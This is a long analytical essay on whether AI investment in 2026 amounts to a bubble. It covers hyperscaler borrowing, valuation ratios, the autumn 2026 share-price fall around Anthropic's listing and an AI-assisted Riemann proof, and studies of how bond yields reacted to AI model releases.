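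AI revenue is easy to miscount. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia sold $75.2 billion of data-centre products in the quarter ending in April 2026, but that is mostly other companies' spending on building, so it belongs on the cost side. Adding Anthropic's sales to the fees it pays its cloud providers would count the same customers' money twice. But if AI makes Meta's advertising more effective, the extra income helps to repay Meta's data centres without appearing as AI revenue.

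Physical limits may also keep companies from building too much. Landoni and Wang point to shortages of electricity, water, parts and land with planning permission. The International Energy Agency, cited by Wang and Chen, projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. If power stations aren't ready in time, some of the planned spending will not happen on schedule. This makes a glut less likely, but it doesn't make the data centres that do get built profitable.

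### How hyperscalers pay for it

European Central Bank (ECB) staff wrote in August 2026 that the hyperscalers' planned investments were becoming too large to fund from cash flow alone. So the companies are borrowing. Dina (2026) reported in *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had doubled their debt to $350 billion by July. Landoni and Wang cite Financial Times figures showing that companies of all kinds had issued about $466 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by October, compared with $101 billion in 2025.

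Much of the rest does not appear as debt. A separate company is set up to own the data centre, usually with the hyperscaler as a minority shareholder. The hyperscaler signs a long lease or promises to buy the computing capacity, and it may guarantee part of the value. The separate company then borrows against those promises from private credit funds and other large investors. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, calls this "shadow borrowing". Under American accounting rules, a lease does not count as a liability until the building or equipment goes into use.

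*European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the joint venture behind Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet. The ECB estimated in November 2026 that eight companies, including Nvidia, Oracle and Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter. A day earlier, the US Federal Reserve had counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies, using a different method. Much of the money in both totals is rent for services the companies will receive over many years, rather than loans, but the hyperscalers must pay it even if customers don't come.

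The borrowing is weak evidence of overbuilding, because a company may borrow when demand for its product outruns its cash or when it is spending foolishly. Lenders' reactions are only slightly more informative. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament in a letter of 6 November that large bond issues had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs, but that the effects on other companies' bonds had so far been small and temporary (Lagarde 2026). Lenders would want more interest if they doubted that the data centres would be profitable, but also if there were simply a lot of bonds to sell.

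Borrowing is more relevant to how much damage a disappointment would do. The ECB expects that if earnings fall short, the debt will gradually move onto the hyperscalers' own balance sheets and their credit ratings will worsen. Lichtenberg compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup took back $49 billion of assets it had kept in separate investment vehicles. The comparison is about who bears the losses, and it would hold whether they came from poor technology, low prices or too many buildings.

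Revenue growth is also weaker evidence against the earnings claim when chip makers finance their own customers. They sometimes lend to the cloud companies and AI developers that buy their chips, or own shares in them, so part of the demand for chips comes from the sellers' own money. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". For example, strong revenue growth might have a probability of 0.8 if the earnings claim is false. If the claim is true, the probability might be 0.2 without circular financing and 0.5 with it. Strong growth would then lower the probability of the earnings claim from 50% to 20% without circular financing, but only to 38% with it.

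### Why the valuation measures disagree

In November 2026 the American stock market looked cheap by one common measure and very expensive by another. The *forward price-earnings ratio* divides a share's price by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. For the S&P 500, FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) put it at 22.2 in mid-January. By 5 November it had fallen to 17.7, below its ten-year average of 19.1, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). Nvidia's ratio was about 18 in October.

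The *cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio* (CAPE) divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. Landoni and Wang report a CAPE of 41.07 for the S&P 500 on 1 October 2026, up from 39.16 in November 2025, and describe that level as historically high.

Both ratios use nearly the same share price, so they differ this much only because they use different profits. In mid-October the forward ratio was 19.0, which means analysts were forecasting profits about 2.2 times the average of the past decade. The shares will seem reasonably priced to anyone who trusts that forecast, but expensive to anyone who expects profits to drift back towards their past average.

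*Market value to GDP*, a third measure, compares the value of all listed companies with a country's yearly output. It ignores profits entirely, but multiplying and dividing by forecast profits shows how it is related to the forward ratio:

market value / GDP = (market value / forecast profits) × (forecast profits / GDP)

From the start of 2026 to 5 November, forecast profits rose 34% and the S&P 500 rose 7%, according to 24/7 Wall St. The ratio of share prices to forecast profits therefore fell by about 20%. But unless the American economy grew by more than 7% in dollar terms in those ten months, the market became more expensive relative to GDP. By the ECB staff's arithmetic, US GDP is about $33 trillion, so Nvidia's market value of more than $5 trillion equals about 15% of GDP.

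The ratio of market value to GDP makes stocks look overvalued whenever profits take a larger share of the economy, even if that increase is permanent. Profits that American companies earn abroad also distort it. The forward price-to-earnings ratio can make stocks look reasonably priced even when the earnings forecasts are unrealistic. Neither measure shows whether AI profits will last.

### How far to trust the profit forecasts

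By FactSet's count on 3 December, the S&P 500 companies had earned $367.07 per share for 2026, and analysts expected $427.70 for 2027. MarketWatch reports that over the past 25 years analysts' forecasts at the start of a year were too high by 5.9% on average, and were too high in 16 of those years. Correcting for the average error would raise the November ratio from 17.7 to about 18.7. But the historical averages also contain over-optimistic forecasts, so the comparison with them would change only if the current forecasts were unusually wrong.

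Chip makers' shares could be overpriced even if they look cheap relative to forecast profits, because those profits come largely from the hyperscalers' spending. If the hyperscalers cut back and Nvidia's profit came in at half the forecast, a share price of 18 times forecast profit would turn out to be 36 times actual profit. Evidence of overbuilding therefore also bears on the claim about prices, since a company can look cheap because its customers are buying too much.

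Accounting can also overstate the hyperscalers' profits. By Kupperman's breakdown, about $256 billion of their 2026 spending goes to chips. If they spread that cost over six years, they deduct about $43 billion a year from profit. If the chips last only three years, they should deduct about $85 billion a year, so reported profits are about $43 billion a year too high until the companies write the chips off.

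Price-earnings ratios based on past profits would also make Alphabet and Amazon look cheaper if Anthropic were overpriced. Lichtenberg notes that both companies' "other income" comes from raising the value they place on their stakes in Anthropic. When investors pay more for Anthropic, the two companies report higher profits and their ratios fall.

Interest rates matter as well. The Federal Reserve's *Asset Valuations* defines the *equity premium* as the forward earnings-to-price ratio minus the inflation-adjusted interest rate on ten-year government bonds. It is a rough measure of the extra return shareholders get for taking risk. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described it as well below average. Between January and November, the forward price-earnings ratio fell from 22.2 to 17.7, which raised the earnings yield from 4.5% to 5.6%. If real bond rates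 rose by 1.1 points in the same period, shares became no more attractive compared with bonds, even though they became much cheaper relative to earnings.

BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) observed in January that share prices had risen far beyond what the debt market implied about the AI boom. This gap is weak evidence of overpricing, because lenders at best get their money back, while shareholders get everything above that. A small chance of an enormous payoff, of the kind Furman describes, would raise a company's share price and hardly affect its bonds.

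### Tests for explosive prices

Economists also look for bubbles in the shape of the price path. A standard method fits this equation to a stretch of past prices:

change in price = a + b × previous price + noise

The coefficient b measures how much the next price change depends on the current price, and for an ordinary share it is about zero. If b is clearly positive, the price grows faster the higher it gets, as a rational bubble component would. The *SADF* test starts with a short stretch of prices, lengthens it step by step, and keeps the strongest sign of explosive growth. The *GSADF* test also varies the starting date, so it can detect several episodes in one price history.

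Rising profit forecasts would also make b positive. To allow for this, economists can test the ratio of price to forecast profit instead of the price alone. For the S&P 500, that ratio fell by a fifth between January and November 2026, so it did not grow explosively during those months. A test on chip makers' share prices up to June might well have found explosive growth, but the test alone could not have shown whether the cause was a bubble or Nvidia's rapidly growing sales.

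Wang and Chen propose measuring "residual exuberance", the natural logarithm of an asset's price minus that of its estimated fundamental value. A company priced at $1,200 billion and estimated to be worth $1,000 billion has a residual of 0.18. If the analyst used too high a discount rate and the company is really worth $1,200 billion, the true residual is zero. Wang and Chen treat a large residual that persists and grows as stronger evidence of a bubble when it comes with explosive price growth, extreme optimism and weak revenue.

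### What fund managers think

Bank of America's monthly survey asks professional investors directly. In the October round, which JRJ's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报* (2026) reports, 161 managers with $453 billion between them answered between 2 and 8 October. About 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not. Yet the managers' net overweight in technology shares had just risen from 30% to 37%, the highest since August 2020. (Net overweight is the percentage of managers who hold more technology than their benchmark suggests, minus the percentage who hold less. It is not technology's share of their portfolios.)

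Managers were buying more technology shares while almost half of them expected a bubble. This could happen if some managers knowingly bought into a bubble, planning to sell before the others, but also if the optimists did the buying.

A month later, fund managers' net overweight in technology stocks fell to 12%, the largest monthly drop since June 2006. The survey ran from 6 to 12 November and covered 169 managers with $461 billion, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). Al Bayan's *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026) reports that 38% of them said companies were spending too much on AI. Asked where a credit crisis was most likely to begin, 38% named hyperscaler bonds and 30% private credit, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006*. Only 3% expected a recession.

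Kommersant links the change of mood to the results of the US congressional elections on 3 November. Whatever the cause, the usefulness of AI and the life of a chip can hardly have changed enough in five weeks to explain a drop of 25 points. The survey is good evidence of what investors feared and how they traded, but weak evidence for the overbuilding and price claims, because the managers saw the same spending plans and valuation ratios as everyone else. Their pessimism and the autumn's lower share prices are not separate pieces of evidence, since managers who sell technology shares push the prices down.

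## What did the autumn of 2026 show?

Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that experts had expected to stay open for years, and Nvidia lost almost half its market value. If AI shares are bets on what AI will be able to do, they should have risen. The episode is an imperfect test of that view, because a scandal, an election and rising interest rates also affected the shares in those weeks.

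### From the October peak to Anthropic's flotation

The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares both peaked on 6 October. That day, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. The mathematician Olle Häggström recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) that he called the release perhaps the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. The peak and the release were probably unrelated, but shares began to fall just as AI's results in mathematics became spectacular.

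The first large falls followed the companies' quarterly results. On 29 October Alphabet's shares dropped 13%, their worst day on record. In *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, Lang and Uberti (2026) attribute the drop to slower growth in Google's search advertising, caused partly by searches in its own "AI mode". Intel fell 29% the next day, also a record, after forecasting a long slump in sales of personal computers. The AI boom had raised the price of memory chips enough to hurt the PC market. Strong demand for AI therefore contributed to both companies' problems. October was the Nasdaq's worst month in more than a year.

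On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, promising tougher regulation of AI, and voters in many places backed moratoriums on new data centres. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) reports that by 12 November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid suspicions of an affair with a woman thought to be spying for China. Nvidia then announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, and raised its revenue forecast for 2027, but its shares kept falling.

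Investors hoped that Anthropic would turn the market around. On 19 November the company listed its shares in the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) ever held. It sold them at $83 each. The price reached $115.10 soon after trading opened and closed at about $97, 17% above the offering price.

### The Riemann proof and the fall of 20 November

The next day, Nvidia's shares fell 14%, the Nasdaq 5.3% and the S&P 500 3.7%, according to Bomey (2026) in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Anthropic fell 8.5% to close at $88.91. Nvidia was now 47.5% below its October peak, a loss of more than $2.5 trillion. The Nasdaq was down 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. An index of chip makers had fallen 38%, according to Newman (2026) in *Rick on CNN*, just short of the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues counted as a crash.

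Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis that same Friday. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a precise statement about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written programs had checked the proof.

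Few people had expected a solution so soon. Häggström notes that days earlier, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and that a month before that, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

The news came during trading, although Marcus wrote that it came just after the market closed. Sutherland (2026) had compiled the whole proof at MIT by 11.43 a.m. New York time, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. At 12.08 p.m. the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians were excited and Wall Street less so, since Anthropic's shares were down about 12% on the day. The shares closed down 8.5%, so they gained about 4% that afternoon. Traders may have been responding to the proof, or buying after a sharp fall.

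Economists usually measure the effect of news by comparing a share's price movement with what its past behaviour would predict for that day. Anthropic's shares had traded for only one day, which left almost no past behaviour to use. Traders also had reason to doubt the proof at first. At 1.35 p.m. the news agency AFP was still reporting that nobody had independently verified it (*Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math’s greatest riddle*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Alpöge acknowledged that people might be cynical about the timing.

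### Prices since then

The Lean community certified the proof on a Saturday, so investors could first trade on the news on Monday 23 November. That day Nvidia's board reinstated Huang and the company's shares soared. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* that Anthropic's shares sank below their offer price and had touched $76 by Tuesday afternoon. Peter Anderson, who runs an investment firm, told Reuters that Anthropic's shares, like most new listings, had probably been overpriced at the IPO.

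They then rose by about 11% on Friday 27 November and almost 16% the following Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the low point of the previous week, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) the December record:

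| Anthropic's share price | |
|---|---|
| Offer price, 19 November | $83.00 |
| Highest price, 19 November | $115.10 |
| Close, 20 November | $88.91 |
| Lowest price, week of 23 November | $73.85 |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 |
| Highest price, 3 December | $123.18 |

Anthropic's share price rose by two-thirds from its lowest point to its highest in less than two weeks. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) points out that Anthropic is about to join the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, and funds that copy the index will have to buy its shares. This is one possible reason for the rise, and it is unrelated to AI's abilities.

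Other AI shares recovered less steadily. On 1 December the Nasdaq gained 1.3% and the chip maker AMD rose 8.4%, after the robotaxi company Waymo chose its processors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). On 4 December the Nasdaq lost 2.3%. The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,301.65, below its level at the end of November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). Nvidia led the fall, while health-care shares rose.

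### Why a theorem did not raise share prices

Marcus asked why the proof was not "immediately rescuing the market". One reason he gave was that mathematics is unusually easy to check. He also stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from the result about how to do mathematics. He quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who wrote that solving the hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better" or work out a company's tax. He also quoted Sebastien Krier of Anthropic's rival Google DeepMind, who wrote that an old problem in pure mathematics "does not immediately widen Anthropic's operating margins".

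Both remarks are about the steps between an ability and a profit. A proof shows that a model can do a task with help, but few customers pay for proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for this one if it appears in a peer-reviewed journal and survives two years of scrutiny. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to about $1 million every eight minutes.

A theorem could still matter to shareholders as a sign of what AI will do next. Häggström argues that skill in mathematics has much in common with skill in AI research, and that the best systems may be able to speed up their own development within months. He fears this could end in disaster, which would leave a company's shares worth little. But an investor who accepted his forecast and expected things to go well should have paid more for Anthropic.

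Furman's argument about small chances of enormous payoffs allows a rough estimate of how much the proof could have added to Anthropic's value. Newman put that value at about $1.1 trillion on 20 November. If the proof convinced investors that the company's chance of being worth $20 trillion, instead of $200 billion, was one percentage point higher, that would add $198 billion, or 18%. The shares lost 8.5% that day, but by 3 December they had risen 39% above that day's close. An increase of about two percentage points would justify the whole rise, but nobody can say how much of it the proof caused.

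The slow response makes it hard to conclude that investors thought the proof unimportant. But the episode does show that an AI company's share price can fall on the day its technology does something experts had not expected for a decade, and keep falling for days after others have confirmed the result.

### What else was pushing prices down

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in more than three years. Ten-year government bonds yielded nearly 5% by the week of the flotation and 5.08% on 2 December, when traders were almost certain of another rise the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Higher rates make borrowing for data centres more expensive and lead investors to discount future profits more heavily.

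The example company in the finance section was worth $1,000 billion at a discount rate of 9%. Raising the rate by two-thirds of a percentage point would cut its value by almost 12%, about as much as the S&P 500 fell. The rate would have to rise to 13.5% to cut the value by 47.5%, the amount Nvidia's shares fell. Higher interest rates could therefore explain much of the fall in the whole market, though not in Nvidia's shares, even if no one overpaid in October.

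Nvidia had problems of its own. Most of its fall came in the weeks of the scandal, since by Baker's figure it was still worth more than $5 trillion on 2 November. On 20 November Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American share-market regulator, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Members of Congress from both parties were also examining its chip sales abroad. On 2 December the shares fell more than 3% because lawmakers said Huang's explanations had not convinced them. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager, told Xinhua that investors had given Huang "a pass" but lawmakers and regulators had not.

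The scandal cannot explain the falls in October, which came before it. The votes against data centres cannot explain them either, though they may have made November worse. If the votes lead companies to build fewer data centres, Nvidia will sell fewer chips and its shares will be worth less. The industry will also be less likely to build too many, so the same votes can be evidence against the overbuilding claim.

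Investors were also worried about the industry's borrowing, and NPR describes fears that trouble at one or two of its closely linked companies could spread to the others. Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about financing its own customers. That should make its revenue more trustworthy, but may also reduce it.

Dan Ives, the analyst who had called 2025 a 1996 moment, described the combination as a "perfect storm". He thought investors were panicking and selling was a mistake. With so many causes within the same few weeks, nobody can work out from the prices how much each contributed.

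### Did a bubble burst?

On 12 November, in conversation with Bernstein and Furman, Krugman said that he was "surprisingly uncertain" whether AI was a bubble. Eleven days later he wrote that it was one and that it had popped. He said he was less confident than he had been about the housing bubble 20 years earlier, because AI is a radically new technology and may not follow historical patterns.

Krugman doubts that he understands AI or its markets well enough to forecast revenue, so he relied on the ratio of market value to GDP, known as the Buffett indicator. On 30 September the ratio was well above its level at the peak of the dot-com boom. AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500's value and accounted for most of the ratio's rise. Faster economic growth or higher profits could justify so high a ratio, but he noted that productivity was growing only slightly faster than its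 20-year average, and he doubted that today's AI companies would be the ones to keep the higher profits.

Krugman's claim is about prices but depends on a claim about earnings, and he called AI "a remarkable technology" while making it. His main figure dates from September, so it supported the claim just as well on 12 November, when he was unsure. The biggest change between then and this claim was the fall in share prices. That fall may have made the warnings feel more urgent, but it did not show that the earlier prices were too high.

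Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, a *Wall Street Journal* column published on 22 November, compared how far some well-known technology shares had dropped from their highs in 2000 and in 2026:

| Company | Fall from high to end of 2000 | Fall from high to 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
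| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall is 52% in the first column and 51% in the second. Mackintosh thinks it would be hard to tell from these figures alone which year the bubble burst. The whole market also fell by similar amounts, with the S&P 500 losing almost 15% by the end of 2000 and 12% by late November 2026. In both years investors moved money into safer shares, such as utilities in 2000 and health care in 2026.

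The comparison covers only companies that survived the dot-com crash, so it leaves out the ones that lost everything. It also shows only that prices followed a similar path. That similarity is most of what matters under the price-path definition of a bubble, but it is weak evidence under the cash definition. Intel's forecast of weak computer sales, for example, was genuinely bad news.

Newman thinks the fall was too small to call a burst. The Nasdaq lost more than four times as much in the dot-com crash and did not regain its 2000 peak until 2015. Krugman would reply that the dot-com crash did not happen all at once either. By his account, its first stage was about as large as the fall in November 2026, and a lull followed before prices went lower. Mackintosh adds that the crash led to a recession, which helped set off another deep fall in 2001. Newman's test would have found no burst bubble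 after the first stage of the dot-com crash. But prices often fall 18% without falling further, so neither the resemblance to that crash nor the partial recovery since November shows where prices will go next.

In the *Newsweek* article *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) argues that investors were judging how companies pay for AI, not AI itself. Chip makers' results had contained no bad surprises, and hyperscalers' profits had broadly met expectations. But borrowing was no longer cheap, just as Anthropic's flotation was testing how much investors would pay. On this view, the fall could help the technology by pushing companies towards uses of AI that earn back their cost.

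This reading explains better than the others why good technical news and falling shares could coincide. It fits the hyperscalers and the cloud companies that borrow heavily. It fits Anthropic's rebound less well, because by 2 December its shares had far more than recovered even though government bonds paid more than at the flotation. Croucher acknowledges that some of the selling was not careful judgement, and that a lasting correction looks much like a passing panic while it is happening.

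The economist Nouriel Roubini, known as "Dr Doom" for his warnings before the 2008 financial crisis, reached the opposite conclusion to Krugman. His column *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2026), which RealClearPolitics listed on 3 December, says that people have greatly exaggerated the risk of an unsustainable bubble. Roubini accepts that the scandals and Nvidia's financing of its own customers are valid concerns. But he attributes the fall to a series of particular events, above all Huang's brief removal, followed by Anthropic's disappointing second day.

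According to Wallstreetcn's *“末日博士”鲁比尼* (2026), Roubini told Bloomberg in September that the world was in a genuine investment boom, with large technology companies spending heavily on infrastructure and investors expecting higher productivity in return. He had also listed rising bond yields and a market correction among the risks. Both happened, so the autumn did not contradict him.

But heavy investment is not evidence against overbuilding, and expected productivity gains don't show that shares are fairly priced. Roubini's explanation of the fall also leaves out October, when Huang was still in his job. If the boom can include corrections of this size without being a bubble, Roubini needs to say what outcome would count against his claim, just as people betting on a burst have to agree in advance on what would count as one.

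## Can markets tell us what AI will be able to do?

Anyone judging AI's progress by share prices in autumn 2026 would have concluded that it was going badly. Interest rates might be a better guide. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term interest rates would already be high if investors expected *transformative AI* within a few decades. By this they meant AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Rates were low, so either investors thought such AI was far off or the bond market was making an enormous mistake.

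### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

The argument is about the *real* interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Most people would rather spend a spare dollar now than lend it for a year, and d is the yearly rate of that impatience. People who expect to be richer next year have another reason to spend now, because an extra dollar matters less to them when they have more. How much less depends on a, which measures how strongly people dislike having plenty in one year and little in another. If a is 1, someone who will spend 10% more next year values an extra dollar then at 1/1.10, or about 91 cents, before counting impatience.

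People will lend only if the interest makes up for both:

1 + r = (1 + d) × (1 + g)^a

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth in people's spending. At low rates this is almost the same as:

r = d + a × g

If d is 1% and a is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Chow and colleagues assumed that transformative AI would bring growth of 30% a year if it went well, which gives 31%. If the rate stayed at 3% while people expected 10% growth, most would want to borrow against their future wealth and few would want to lend, so the rate would rise until enough people were willing to lend.

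Expecting a catastrophe also raises interest rates, because a lender who may not be alive to collect the money has less reason to lend. The chance of extinction acts like extra impatience, so a 1% yearly chance that everyone dies adds about one percentage point to r. Chow and colleagues give an extreme example with a 50% chance of extinction within a year and no growth. Borrowers would then expect to repay their loans only half the time, so borrowing would be a bargain at any interest rate below 100%.

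At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues calculated how much various forecasts of transformative AI should add to that rate, assuming a 15% chance that the AI would cause extinction:

| Chance of transformative AI | Percentage points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
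| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The last two rows are the strongest part of the argument, because real rates in the data had never gone above 5%. The effects in the first two rows are too small to detect. Assuming no transformative AI, the model predicted a rate of 2.8%, which was 1.2 points too high. An error of that size could hide a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

Inferring growth from the interest rate also requires a value for a, which nobody knows precisely. If d is 1%, a real rate of 3% means that people expect growth of 2% if a is 1, but 4% if a is 0.5 and 1% if a is 2. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the argument, compared interest rates with professional growth forecasts from up to 89 countries. When forecasts of ten-year growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose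 by about half a point on average. The forecasts explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in real rates.

The rise in bond yields to about 5% in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that investors expect AI to speed up growth. If investors expect inflation of 2%, the real rate is about 3%, which is what the formula gives for ordinary growth of 2%.

### What bond yields did when new models came out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields changed around news about AI. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. The paper uses 15 usable dates of major model releases by five developers in 2023 and 2024. For each date, it compares American bond yields 15 trading days before the release with yields 15 trading days after it.

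Yields on most of the bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at the median release. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 3%. To see whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same two years. About 4% of the random sets produced a median change as unusual as the real one for 30-year bonds, compared with about 23% for one-year bonds.

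They had expected unusually large movements in both directions, since some models impress investors and others disappoint them. Instead, the movements were of ordinary size and mostly downward.

By the formula, lower yields mean investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an abundance so great that money hardly matters. If only the chance of an extreme outcome changed, the average release lowered the annual chance by about 0.2 percentage points. The economics blog Marginal Revolution answered the title question of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) with "No", but Andrews and Farboodi, who wrote the paper, concluded something closer to yes. Government bonds have no direct connection with AI, so if new models move their prices, investors must think AI could affect the whole economy.

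Forecasters on Metaculus reacted in the opposite direction, and their median date for a weak form of general AI moved earlier around the releases. If bond investors had also come to expect it sooner and had followed the formula, yields would have risen.

In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi extended the study to 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and did not change significantly around the other 13. The pattern is therefore stronger than in the first study and harder to reconcile with the formula.

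The numbers are also implausible if taken literally. If only the chance of an extreme outcome changed, the 30 releases together lowered the yearly chance by about 2.9 percentage points. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, investors must have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, or about 59% over 30 years, unless other news raised it between releases. With d at 1%, a yearly chance of 2.9% would have put the real rate near 4% in 2022 even without growth, but the 30-year rate was 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi call their estimates large and the model restrictive, and consider several other explanations.

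### Open-weight models

Nearly all the models in these studies were closed. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 47 models from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open-weight. The added models included ones from Meta, Alibaba and the French developer Mistral.

Fifteen trading days after a closed release, yields on 30-year bonds were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below the general trend. After an open-weight release, they were 0.11 to 0.15 points above it. Across all 47 releases, Björkegren found an effect too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Including open-weight models removes a large cumulative fall in yields, which would have meant that investors had become much gloomier about growth or much less worried about extinction.

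The two kinds of model use similar technology, so a difference in what AI can do is unlikely to explain the gap. Björkegren found that the model's quality, its distance from the best models and the country that produced it did not consistently explain it either. Open-weight models might spread the gains from AI more widely, or lead more companies to borrow to build their own systems, which would push rates up. Both explanations are guesses about who will use AI and who will profit from it.

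The evidence for the rise is weaker than for the fall. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open-weight releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend, though the gap between the two kinds of release usually remained. Andrews and Farboodi found that adding Meta and DeepSeek to their sample changed little, so the total depends on which open-weight releases a researcher counts. The two studies also disagree about forecasts. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the expected date of general AI earlier and those that moved it later.

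### Too few releases and too much other news

The 2026 study covers only 30 release dates, 16 of them in 2025. Its main version looks at the 30 trading days on each side of a release, so an average trading day in 2025 fell within the windows of almost four releases. The study separates their effects statistically by assuming that they add up. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, chance would produce the overall result 13% of the time with this window and about 4% of the time with a window of 15 days on each side.

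Dropping any single date leaves the results much the same, but dropping certain combinations of two or three dates removes the statistical significance. One suspect date is 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model, because Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier.

Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days, or two to three weeks, before a typical release. Leaks could explain this, since developers let some outsiders test models early. But METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 only seven days before the public did, so leaks would have to start earlier or spread through rumour. The fall could also have another cause.

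Interest rates also move for reasons other than AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about AI's effect on interest rates. One governor, Miran, argued that tariffs and other fiscal policy were pushing the underlying rate down strongly. Inflation, ageing populations and government borrowing matter too. When Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, long-term bond yields still fell around the 17 "faster" releases. Those controls make coincidence less likely but cannot rule it out.

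### Rapid growth with low interest rates

Even if AI news really does move yields, lower yields might be good news about growth. The simple formula treats the future as certain. Allowing for uncertainty adds a term:

r = d + a × g − ½ × a² × V

V, the variance of growth, measures how unsure people are about it. Uncertain people save more as a precaution, which pushes the rate down. Suppose a is 1 and AI raises expected growth from 2% to 4%, but investors now think growth could easily be 20 points higher or lower than that. The extra growth adds two points to the rate and the uncertainty subtracts two (½ × 0.2² = 0.02), so the rate doesn't change.

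Inequality can have a larger effect. In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract given in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). AI makes the owners of risky assets richer, while people who live on wages and hold safe bonds may become poorer and want to save more. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models another explanation, in which an AI boom enriches people who save most of what they gain, so more money goes into safe assets. Chow and colleagues had replied to this kind of objection in 2023, arguing that rich investors have the most influence on prices and would also want to spend their future wealth early, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefiting most people.

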